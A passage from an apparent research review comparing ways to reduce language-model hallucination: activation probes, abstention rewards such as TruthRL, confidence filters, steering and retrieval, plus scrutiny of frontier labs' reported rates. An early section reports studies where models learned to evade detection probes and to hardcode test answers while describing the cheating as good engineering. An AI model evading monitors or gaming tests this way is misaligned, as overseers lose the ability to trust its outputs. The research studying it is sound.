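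The reward probes also still worked on the trained model. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 remarks for each claim, reading activations from the trained model in one test and from the original in another. About 55% of the caught claims were corrected or retracted in both tests. The monitor caught 62% of unsupported claims before training and 61% after it, when the remarks were kept out of the text. But the monitor's score was never part of the reward, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen if developers trained against a detector. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that training for more than their 360 steps might change the result.

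### Evidence from other experiments

Experiments on problems other than hallucination have had mixed results. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026), from the AI safety group Aether, reviews the main ones.

In RL-Obfuscation, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe failed to detect, and the models learned to do it. About 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so the activations themselves had changed. Probes that scored single tokens were easy to evade, while probes that took the highest score in a passage or used attention stayed robust. Goodfire's reward probes use attention. But the experiment rewarded the behavior the probe was meant to catch, so an honest model could not have earned a high reward.

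In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic setting, in which models had to write code and could cheat by hardcoding the answer to the test. The researchers penalized this with a deception probe. Some models learned to evade the probe, for example by describing the cheating as good engineering. With a large enough probe penalty and a strong KL penalty, the models became honest and passed as many tests as models that had no incentive to cheat.

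Taufeeque and colleagues also found that probes can fail even when nobody trains against them. General deception probes ranked honest and deceptive responses almost perfectly at first, but after ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating, they were correct only 38% to 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models had apparently come to represent cheating as acceptable. A new probe trained on the same kind of task still detected the cheating perfectly. Anyone using a hallucination probe would therefore need to check it again after every round of training, even if the training doesn't involve the probe.

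Hallucination may be an easier case than deception. The Aether review suggests that RLFR avoided evasion because a model can easily learn to state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise. Developers can also use a grader with web search to test whether claims are true without looking at the activations. If a model learned to fool the probes, its probe scores would improve but the grader's ratings would not. Developers have no comparable outside check on whether a model is sincere, so critics care more about protecting deception probes than hallucination probes.

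## Comparing the methods on the same questions

The results so far come from different models, questions and graders, so nobody can rank the methods by comparing numbers across papers. A few studies have run several methods on the same model and questions. They cover fine-tuning, RL, retrieval and activation-based filters fairly well, but they barely cover steering.

### TruthRL against older methods

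*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own RL method with fine-tuning, older kinds of RL and retrieval. The method gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the same fixed reward that KARL's researchers used as a baseline.

TruthRL's reward works because GRPO compares each response with the average of its group. Suppose a group has one abstention and one wrong answer. A right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so neither beats the average and training favors neither. TruthRL gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1. The average is −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely and the wrong answer less likely.

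In a group of G responses with c correct and w wrong, the average score is (c − w)/G. An abstention scores 0, which is (w − c)/G above the average. Training therefore reinforces abstaining on a question when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, and discourages it when the reverse is true.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions from CRAG. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. In their version of R-Tuning, they labelled a question "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers was right. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards the kind of answer people prefer, and RLKF is the RL method from *Rejection Improves Reliability*. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, and abstentions make up the share not covered by each pair of figures.

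| Wrong / correct | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, retrieval | Qwen, no retrieval | Qwen, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.1% / 32.1% | 54.1% / 37.7% | 61.4% / 22.7% | 46.5% / 38.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 75.2% / 24.8% | 58.9% / 41.1% | 78.7% / 21.3% | 59.1% / 40.9% |
| R-Tuning | 33.5% / 19.9% | 48.8% / 40.1% | 11.3% / 9.8% | 35.6% / 37.7% |
| RLHF | 57.8% / 20.7% | 49.6% / 42.9% | 62.5% / 21.8% | 45.6% / 41.8% |
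| RLKF | 34.7% / 24.9% | 35.4% / 37.0% | 39.1% / 16.5% | 18.7% / 31.3% |
| RL, right or wrong | 63.3% / 36.7% | 47.7% / 52.2% | 70.6% / 28.6% | 50.1% / 47.9% |
| TruthRL | 20.5% / 31.0% | 18.8% / 44.4% | 12.9% / 18.6% | 14.6% / 37.6% |

Without retrieval, R-Tuning cut Llama's wrong answers by 19.6 points and its correct answers by 12.2. The model was wrong on 63% of the questions it answered, compared with 62% before training, so on average it was no better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. TruthRL cut wrong answers by 32.6 points and correct answers by only 1.1, and the model was wrong on 40% of the questions it answered.

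With retrieval alone, Llama's wrong answers rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%, while correct answers rose by 5.6 points and abstentions fell from 14.8% to 8.2%. Adding retrieval to TruthRL raised correct answers from 31.0% to 44.4% and left wrong answers nearly unchanged. On Llama, then, most of the extra correct answers came from retrieval, while TruthRL's reward removed most of the wrong ones.

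Qwen differs in two ways. Retrieval alone cut its wrong answers by 15 points, and TruthRL without retrieval made it abstain on 68.5% of questions and lowered its share of correct answers by 4 points. With R-Tuning, Qwen gave slightly fewer wrong answers than with TruthRL, but only about half as many correct ones.

Training with the right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers in all four settings and almost no abstentions. On Llama with retrieval, it beats TruthRL only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about a quarter of the benefit of a correct one.

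The two abstention methods also behaved differently outside their training subject. The original model got 83.0% of the GSM8K school maths problems right. After R-Tuning on CRAG, it refused 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, whereas after TruthRL it got 84.6% right.

TruthRL's results depend heavily on the grader used in training. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. A rule-based check probably rejects many correct answers for their wording, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

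TruthRL's gains are smaller on larger models. It cut wrong answers by 24 points on Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval on CRAG, from 43.5% to 19.4%, the result quoted in the paper's abstract. It cut them by 9 points on Qwen2.5-32B. On Llama-3.3-70B, wrong answers averaged over the four benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while correct answers stayed at about 51%. GPT-5 got 28.3% wrong and 65.1% right on the same benchmarks.

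Retrieval sometimes increases abstention. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about features added to the game *Minecraft* after the date of the documents available to the models. One search that returned five passages made models admit ignorance more often in 38 of 40 configurations. Letting the model search up to twice more undid some of that gain in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. A single set of passages that omits a feature may show the model what is missing, while more searching brings more related text to guess from.

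### Trained abstention against a filter

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares software filters that withhold doubtful answers with three models trained to abstain using R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, an RL method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. One filter was a probe on the activations at the end of the answer, so this is the most direct comparison of an interpretability tool with abstention training.

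The other filters did not use activations. The strongest of them, *semantic entropy*, samples ten more answers and measures how much their meanings differ. For each trained model, Zhang and colleagues set the filter to let through exactly as many answers as that model gave. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, without retrieval. The table shows the average percentage of given answers that were wrong.

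| Coverage taken from | The trained model itself | Original model, entropy filter | Original model, probe filter | Model trained for accuracy, probe filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

A probe on the original model beat R-Tuning and UCPO but lost to TruthRL. Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL won because training improved the model's answers, with a net gain of about five correct answers for every hundred it gave. TruthRL and the entropy filter were about equally good at choosing which answers to withhold. The original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions where TruthRL abstained and 84.6% of those where the filter did.

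That suggested a simpler recipe, which Zhang and colleagues call TAPS. They trained the model with a right-or-wrong reward and then fitted a new probe to filter its answers. Compared with three versions of TruthRL, TAPS had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons and averaged 1.5 points lower overall. The whole average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where the error rate was 5 points lower, while on the other two models it was 0.3 points higher.

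On the original models, reading activations worked about as well as sampling extra answers. It was more useful after accuracy training, which damaged Llama's own confidence signals, while a refitted probe still worked. A probe also takes less compute than semantic entropy. It needs a set of graded answers once and then runs one small classifier on each response, whereas semantic entropy needs ten more responses every time.

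A filter is also easier to adjust than an abstention reward. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and coverage differed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. In a separate test, coverage dropped abruptly when the reward moved from −1 to −0.9, and further increases changed little. This fits He and colleagues' finding that GRPO's normalization hides the size of a penalty. Wei and colleagues got more control from the same three rewards on CRAG with retrieval, where abstention ranged from 15.4% to 33.7%.

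Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared a trained policy with a filter under one scoring rule and got a worse result for RL. The rule, which He and colleagues also used, gives 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one, so at t = 0.85 one mistake cancels nearly six correct answers. Terven and colleagues used Qwen3-14B and averaged the scores at t = 0.65 and t = 0.85.

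The study trained four versions of an RL policy. One filter used the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, corrected on 500 TriviaQA questions. The study also trained a *selector*, an add-on to the model that predicts whether an answer to a question is right.

| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Error rate when answering | Natural Questions: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
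| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best of the four RL policies | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Refusing every question | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector gave one and a half times as many answers as the filter, with a lower error rate. On Natural Questions, every method scored below a program that refuses everything. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the filter and the selector only on TriviaQA, so the Natural Questions result tests whether the confidence scores transfer to other trivia questions. The scores that worked on TriviaQA failed on Natural Questions.

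The RL result is weak evidence against RL. Each policy trained on only 504 questions, while the selector had 2,000, and results varied so much between random seeds that no difference between versions of the policy was reliable. The training reward also required an exact match with the reference answer. A person who reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found that 40 the matcher had marked wrong were right. Wei and colleagues saw a rule-based check lead TruthRL to abstain on nearly every question, so the grader may have hurt the RL policies here too.

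### Steering and probes against training and prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the broadest early comparison of steering with prompting and fine-tuning. It tested the methods on two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. One test measured how well each method detected a concept in a text. The other measured how well it made the model include the concept in its replies, and a language model gave each reply a single score from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency.

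| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is chance) | Producing the concept (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.62 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Simple tools that read activations detected a concept as well as asking a model whether it was present. Using the same directions to change the activations worked far worse than a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later used people's tags on forum posts, instead of machine-written descriptions, to choose and label sparse autoencoder latents. This brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA on AxBench, but still below prompting.

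AxBench does not test truthfulness, and abstaining is a single behavior that chat models already have, so it may be easier to steer than a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge. Experiments on factual questions rarely compare a steering vector with abstention training. CASAL's comparison with GRPO comes closest, but CASAL writes the steering into the weights. Comparisons of steering with retrieval on the same questions are even harder to find.

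Many steering papers report scores on TruthfulQA, which makes the methods harder to compare. *EasySteer* (2025) reports that one steering vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7%, but multiple-choice accuracy doesn't show how often a model abstains. On written answers, *IDEEA* (2026) found that Inference-Time Intervention and a similar method tended to make chat models give replies like "I have no comment". The benchmark counts these replies as truthful, so some of the gain credited to steering probably comes from abstention.

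Steering towards abstention may also miss the worst errors, the confident ones that users are least likely to catch. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models at several strengths, and in every case abstention changed more on questions the model got wrong while unsure than on those it got wrong with confidence.

Reading activations has a clearer advantage when the question is whether a supplied document contains the answer. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, 2026) computes one fixed direction for Qwen2.5-7B, the average activation for documents with the answer minus the average for documents without it. The model abstains when a new case scores low along that direction. This gave the right decision 83% of the time, and accuracy fell by less than 3 points on a different question set. Training the same judgment into the model's weights with LoRA led to a 22-point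 drop, which left it less accurate than asking the model whether its document was sufficient.

### The results side by side

The next table collects as many results as possible from one benchmark, Natural Questions. Rows with the same letter come from one experiment and can be compared with each other. Group A is from Wei and colleagues, B from Zhang and colleagues and C from Terven and colleagues. A dash marks a number the study does not report, and an asterisk marks a row that cannot be compared with any other. Where a study gives only coverage and error rates, the shares are calculated from them by multiplication.

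| Family | Model | Benchmark | Wrong | Correct | Abstained | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. None (original model) | Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 49.2% | 43.9% | 6.9% | One answer |
| A. Abstention fine-tuning (R-Tuning) | Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 42.5% | 25.9% | 31.6% | One answer |
| A. Abstention reward (TruthRL) | Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 30.9% | 43.8% | 25.3% | One answer |
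| A. Retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 50.7% | 44.9% | 4.4% | A search and a longer prompt |
| A. Retrieval and TruthRL | Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 24.9% | 53.7% | 21.4% | A search and a longer prompt |
| B. Abstention reward (TruthRL) | Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 26.0% | 51.4% | 22.5% | One answer |
| B. Entropy filter | Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 31.4% | 46.1% | 22.5% | Ten extra answers |
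| B. Internal: probe filter | Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 30.2% | 47.3% | 22.5% | One small classifier |
| B. Accuracy RL and probe filter | Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 27.2% | 50.2% | 22.5% | One small classifier |
| C. Abstention reward (best RL policy) | Qwen3-14B | Natural Questions | 4.9% | 5.2% | 90.0% | One answer |
| C. Trained selector | Qwen3-14B | Natural Questions | 4.1% | 5.4% | 90.5% | One scoring step |
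| Internal: steering (FineSteer)* | Llama-3-8B | TruthfulQA, written answers | 37.6% | – | – | A vector computed for each question |
| Internal: steering (*EasySteer*)* | Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | – | 62.7% | – | One added vector |

RLFR and CASAL cannot go in the table because RLFR's results count unsupported claims per long answer, and CASAL's paper splits questions into known and unknown ones without giving overall shares.

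Rows from different groups can't be compared, even when they look alike. Groups A and B both apply TruthRL to Llama-3.1-8B and test it on Natural Questions, yet their shares of correct answers differ by 7.6 points. KARL's baseline used the same reward, model and benchmark. Across all three results for nominally the same method, the share of wrong answers ranges from 11.5% to 30.9%, a wider gap than the one between TruthRL and a probe filter within group B. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, which explains part of the difference, but the other two teams both trained on Natural Questions and their results still differ by 14 points. Differences in prompts, graders and batch sizes probably account for much of the rest.

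### A protocol for a fair test

A developer who wants to know which method works best on a particular model can avoid most of these problems.

1. Start every method from the same copy of the model and give each the same training questions. Keep a test set from the same source and another from a different source, because Terven and colleagues' filter failed on its second one.

2. Let every method abstain, including the original model with a suitable sentence in its prompt. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), which uses probes to decide when a retrieval system should refuse, adds an "I don't know" option to all the prompts it competes with.

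3. Test with and without retrieval as separate conditions, and give every method the same passages.

4. Grade all answers with one judge that took no part in training, and check a sample by hand. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 91% of 300 answers, and nearly all its mistakes were correct answers that it rejected.

5. Compare error rates at equal coverage.

6. Give every method the same computing budget, for training and for answering. If one filter samples ten extra answers, let the original model also answer eleven times and take a majority vote. On CRAG, Wei and colleagues found that voting over more samples steadily reduced the original Llama's wrong answers without any training.

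7. Repeat each training run with several random seeds, and include errors of a kind that the training data did not contain. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a model that had learned to refuse one type of hallucination refused only 33% of another type.

Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, scaled to 1,000 questions, illustrate the arithmetic in step 5. The original model answers every question and gets 602 right and 398 wrong. After TruthRL, it answers 727 questions and gets 609 right and 118 wrong. Wrong answers fall by 70%, but some of that drop comes from answering fewer questions.

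To match TruthRL's coverage, the entropy filter keeps the 727 of the original model's 1,000 answers with the highest confidence scores and withholds the other 273. Of the withheld answers, 237 were wrong and 36 were right, which leaves 566 right and 161 wrong. The error rate when answering is 22.1% for the filter and 16.2% for TruthRL. Withholding 273 answers at random would have left the original model's error rate at 39.8% on average.

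The filter removes 60% of the wrong answers without changing the model, and TruthRL gives 43 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions than the filter. TruthRL's 273 abstentions covered 235 questions that the original model had got wrong, two fewer than the filter's abstentions did. TruthRL's advantage comes from about 45 more questions that it learned to answer correctly.

Matching coverage is easy for a filter or a steering vector, because a developer can adjust the threshold or the strength until the method declines exactly 273 questions. A model trained to abstain has one fixed coverage. Adding a filter can lower that coverage but can't recover answers the model never gave, so two abstention-trained models have to be compared at the lower of their coverages.

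## Checking what the frontier labs reported

The controlled comparisons use open models that outsiders can retrain. Only their developers can retrain GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, so the evidence on those models comes from the developers' own figures and from tests that others run on the finished models. Developers publish many of their figures in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model and describe its training, tests and known risks.

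### GPT-5 against o3

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers three kinds of hallucination test. The first uses prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, with search on. A model with web access marks the errors. The second uses open-ended prompts from LongFact and from FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 lists the claims in each answer and checks them online. The third is SimpleQA, run without search.

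The table compares o3 with its successor, gpt-5-thinking, both of which reason before they answer. The LongFact rows cover questions about specific things, such as people and places. The figures for both open-ended tests come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Test | Search | What OpenAI counted | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
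|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-style prompts | On | Wrong claims | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| ChatGPT-style prompts | On | Responses with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |
| LongFact | On | Wrong claims | 5.1% | 0.8% | 84% |
| LongFact | Off | Wrong claims | 7.9% | 1.4% | 82% |
| FActScore | On | Wrong claims | 5.7% | 1.0% | 82% |
| FActScore | Off | Wrong claims | 24.2% | 3.7% | 85% |
| SimpleQA | Off | Wrong answers | 46% | 40% | 13% |

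With search off, the same two models differ by 85% on biographies and by 13% on SimpleQA. OpenAI calls both figures a hallucination rate.

The grader for the ChatGPT-style prompts agreed with human checkers 75% of the time. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people. A fall from 12.7% to 4.5% is probably too large to come from grading alone, but a difference of a few tenths of a point could.

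The choice of o3 as the baseline also makes GPT-5 look better. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, more than twice the rate of the previous reasoning model, o1, according to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*. GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason before answering, did far better than o3 on the open-ended tests. Without search, 1.1% of its LongFact claims and 5.6% of its FActScore claims were wrong. The figures for gpt-5-thinking are 1.4% and 3.7%, and for gpt-5-main, the direct successor to GPT-4o, 1.3% and 6.9%. Much of the fivefold improvement on these tests therefore reversed an increase in errors that came with o3.

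Human Progress, quoting *Nature*, describes a test without internet access in which GPT-5 invented or garbled about half as many citations as GPT-4o, but still got 39% of its citations wrong.

### How much search contributed

Search cannot account for most of the gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, because the gap is as wide with search off. On FActScore, gpt-5-thinking without search (3.7%) beat o3 with search (5.7%).

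Search and the new model mostly remove the same errors, so the credit each gets depends on which is counted first. On FActScore, o3 without search had a 24.2% error rate. Adding search cut that by 18.5 points, switching to gpt-5-thinking without search cut it by 20.5, and doing both cut it by 23.2. Counting search first leaves 4.7 points of improvement for the new model, while counting the new model first leaves 2.7 for search.

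Search may have mattered more for gpt-5-main. The model was no better than GPT-4o on the open-ended tests without search, but it made 26% fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o on the ChatGPT-style prompts with search on. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models to browse well, which would explain the difference. The prompts also differ between those tests, so this is only a guess.

### OpenAI's later releases

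The declines after GPT-5 are harder to combine into one overall decline. AIGazine, a news site, reports figures from the GPT-5.2 system card for prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations.

| Reasoning version of | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 on both measures. GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5.1 but only 27% fewer than GPT-5. A company that always compares a model with its predecessor can therefore report a large drop in errors after a bad release.

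The GPT-5 row also conflicts with the GPT-5 card, where 4.5% of the model's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. In the newer card, one figure is a quarter of its earlier value and the other is 50% higher. The prompts, the grading or the model must have changed between the two cards, so multiplying the reductions from successive cards won't give a valid total since 2025.

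In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* reports that in the company's internal tests, the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. According to heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*, the first result compares the model with the previous default on high-stakes prompts in fields such as medicine, law and finance.

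Testing a newer model on conversations that users flagged for errors can exaggerate progress. Suppose an older and a newer model are equally good, and each makes an error in 10% of conversations, at random. Every conversation that users rightly flagged from the older model contains an error, but the newer model would make one in only about 10% of them, so it would seem to have cut errors by 90%. Rerunning the older model on the same prompts, instead of using its originally flagged answers as the baseline, removes most of this bias.

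OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and changed the reported hallucination rates within hours. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that it listed rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, until 3:11 p.m. By 5:20 p.m. the rates were 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI kept changing the metric after that. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its "best estimate of available model performance". The correction raised the relative reduction from 66% to 79% but narrowed the gap from 8.0 points to 7.4. Astra's lead over Sol is large in both versions, but its exact size is unreliable.

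The baseline also changed. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), published four weeks before Astra, announced an update to make Sol "more reliable with facts" in ChatGPT, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" can mean the model before or after that update.

### The fall from 53.6% to 16.7%

The largest recent claim concerns GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper and faster model that OpenAI released on 26 October 2026. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that it cut factual error rates from 53.6% to 16.7%, a 69% reduction, on OpenAI's own benchmarks at low reasoning effort. Blake does not name the benchmarks or the baseline model, or say whether search was on.

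The baseline is probably GPT-5.6 Terra, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* calls the new model a significant step up from it and has a section headed "A significant step up on factuality and coding". The test is harder to identify. One candidate is "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users", which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, lists directly after "Hallucinations". The starting rate of 53.6% is far above the 1–13% of wrong claims that OpenAI has found on typical ChatGPT prompts, so the test probably used deliberately difficult cases or counted whole responses rather than individual claims.

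This matters because Blake takes the result to mean that Terra fails in about one response in six and that a business should expect a failure rate of at least 16.7% in production. If OpenAI chose the cases because earlier models failed on them, the rate in ordinary use would be much lower. Until someone reports the figures with a named test, a search setting and a count of abstentions, they show little more than a big improvement on hard cases.

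Testing at low reasoning effort is reasonable. In a document on its August updates, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, because that covers the vast majority of usage, and capability tests at the highest. Outside testers often choose high settings, so their results and OpenAI's safety results can come from the same model at opposite ends of its range of reasoning settings.

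### Did GPT-5.5 hallucinate 86% of the time?

In the weeks after OpenAI announced its improvements to GPT-5.5 Instant, the blog post *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2* reported hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download.

The 86% figure is correct. Artificial Analysis's April 2026 benchmark page lists GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting with 57% of answers correct and a score of 20. The score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so 37% of answers were wrong, which is 86% of the 43% that were not correct.

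GPT-5.5 was wrong on 39% of the questions it answered, and its accuracy was the highest on the page. The 86% figure counts only the questions it failed to get right, and gives the share that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The same share for GLM-5.2 was 28%, and the "3x" compares these two shares. GPT-5.5 also gave more wrong answers in total, because GLM-5.2's wrong answers can't exceed 28% of all questions, but how many times more depends on GLM-5.2's accuracy.

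OpenAI's figure of 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims does not contradict this, because it is for claims in long answers that a faster version of the model gave to medical, legal and financial prompts.

### The same test across three companies

Most AA-Omniscience results come with two numbers from which the rest can be calculated, and the next table does this for six models. The GPT-5 row uses results from the benchmark's launch in November 2025. The Gemini 3 rows use Artificial Analysis's March 2026 page, which listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56% correct with a score of 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55% with a score of 33. The last two rows use version 1.1 results from the Artificial Analysis page at the start of November 2026.

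| Model (reasoning setting) | Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 1 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
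| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

The published inputs are whole numbers, so the calculated hallucination rates could be off by up to four points. The last column counts partly correct answers as abstentions. The version 1.1 rows can't be compared directly with the others. Publishing some of the questions doesn't seem to have helped the models. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

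Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest Net Score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Argon was not among the top three Net Scores, so its score was at most 46. This means it answered at most about half of the questions correctly and gave no full answer to most of the rest.

Carbon gives about 9 fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

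### An uneven decline

The hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, has not fallen steadily at any of the three companies. OpenAI's rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5. Google's was 88% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder, and reached 91% with Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. Google's rate then fell with Gemini 3.1 Pro and again with Gemini 4.

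Claude's hallucination rate was low at the benchmark's launch, when Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to it and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. By June 2026, the blog post on GPT-5.5 listed rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48% for Claude Fable 5, and the November figures imply about 69% for Fable 5.1.

The rate rose because it leaves out correct answers, and Fable 5.1 gave far more of them than Claude 4.5 Haiku did a year earlier on the older version. Both models were wrong on about 22% of all questions, but only 24% of the answers Fable 5.1 gave were wrong, compared with 58% of Haiku's. The rise therefore doesn't mean that Claude's answers became less reliable.

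In March 2026 the benchmark's own page listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, which is almost certainly a data error. The Decoder gives the model's accuracy as 36%, so with no errors it would have scored 36. But when it led the benchmark at launch, Artificial Analysis described the frontier models as only slightly above 0.

### Dividing up the declines

Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so any fall in the share of wrong answers equals the combined rise in the shares of correct answers and abstentions. Enough figures are available to do this calculation for four pairs of models. Search was off for all of them, and partly correct answers count as abstentions.

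| Change | Test | Fall in wrong answers | From more correct answers | From more abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | SimpleQA | 5 points | 2 | 3 |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking | SimpleQA | 6 points | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience 1 | 12 points | 18 | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | AA-Omniscience 1 | 18 points | −1 | 19 |

OpenAI's smallest reasoning models belong with the abstention cases, since gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA where o4-mini almost never did.

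The whole decline between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came from answering more questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 admitted ignorance less often. Some of the 18 points may reflect longer reasoning rather than more stored knowledge, because GPT-5.5 was tested at a higher reasoning setting. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps a model recall facts it has already stored, and these totals do not show how much each contributed.

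Gemini 3.1 Pro got about as many questions right as Gemini 3 Pro but gave 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Random refusals would not have produced this result. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined questions at random until it answered only 77% of them, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, it would have got 45% of all questions right and 32% wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55% right and 22% wrong.

Google's own results for the generation before that agree with the outside ones. Google DeepMind (2025) compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS, its set of factuality benchmarks. The error rate fell by 55% on the search questions and by 35% on the questions that test the model's own knowledge. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 88% for both models. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore more accurate with and without search, but no more likely to abstain when it didn't have the answer.

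The improvement on long answers is harder to explain. Without search, gpt-5-thinking's error rate on LongFact and FActScore was at most a fifth of o3's. Both models reason, and they get nearly the same share of SimpleQA right (55% and 54%), so the difference probably comes from which claims they choose to make rather than from reasoning or knowledge. In a biography, a model can leave out a date it is unsure of, while on a SimpleQA question it can only guess or abstain. Results on ChatGPT-style prompts give this explanation some support. OpenAI counted 7.2 correct claims per response for gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3. If all the other claims were wrong, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.3 wrong claims per response and o3 about 1.1, a larger drop than the 0.5 in correct claims. The charts for LongFact and FActScore show only rates, so the same calculation isn't possible there.

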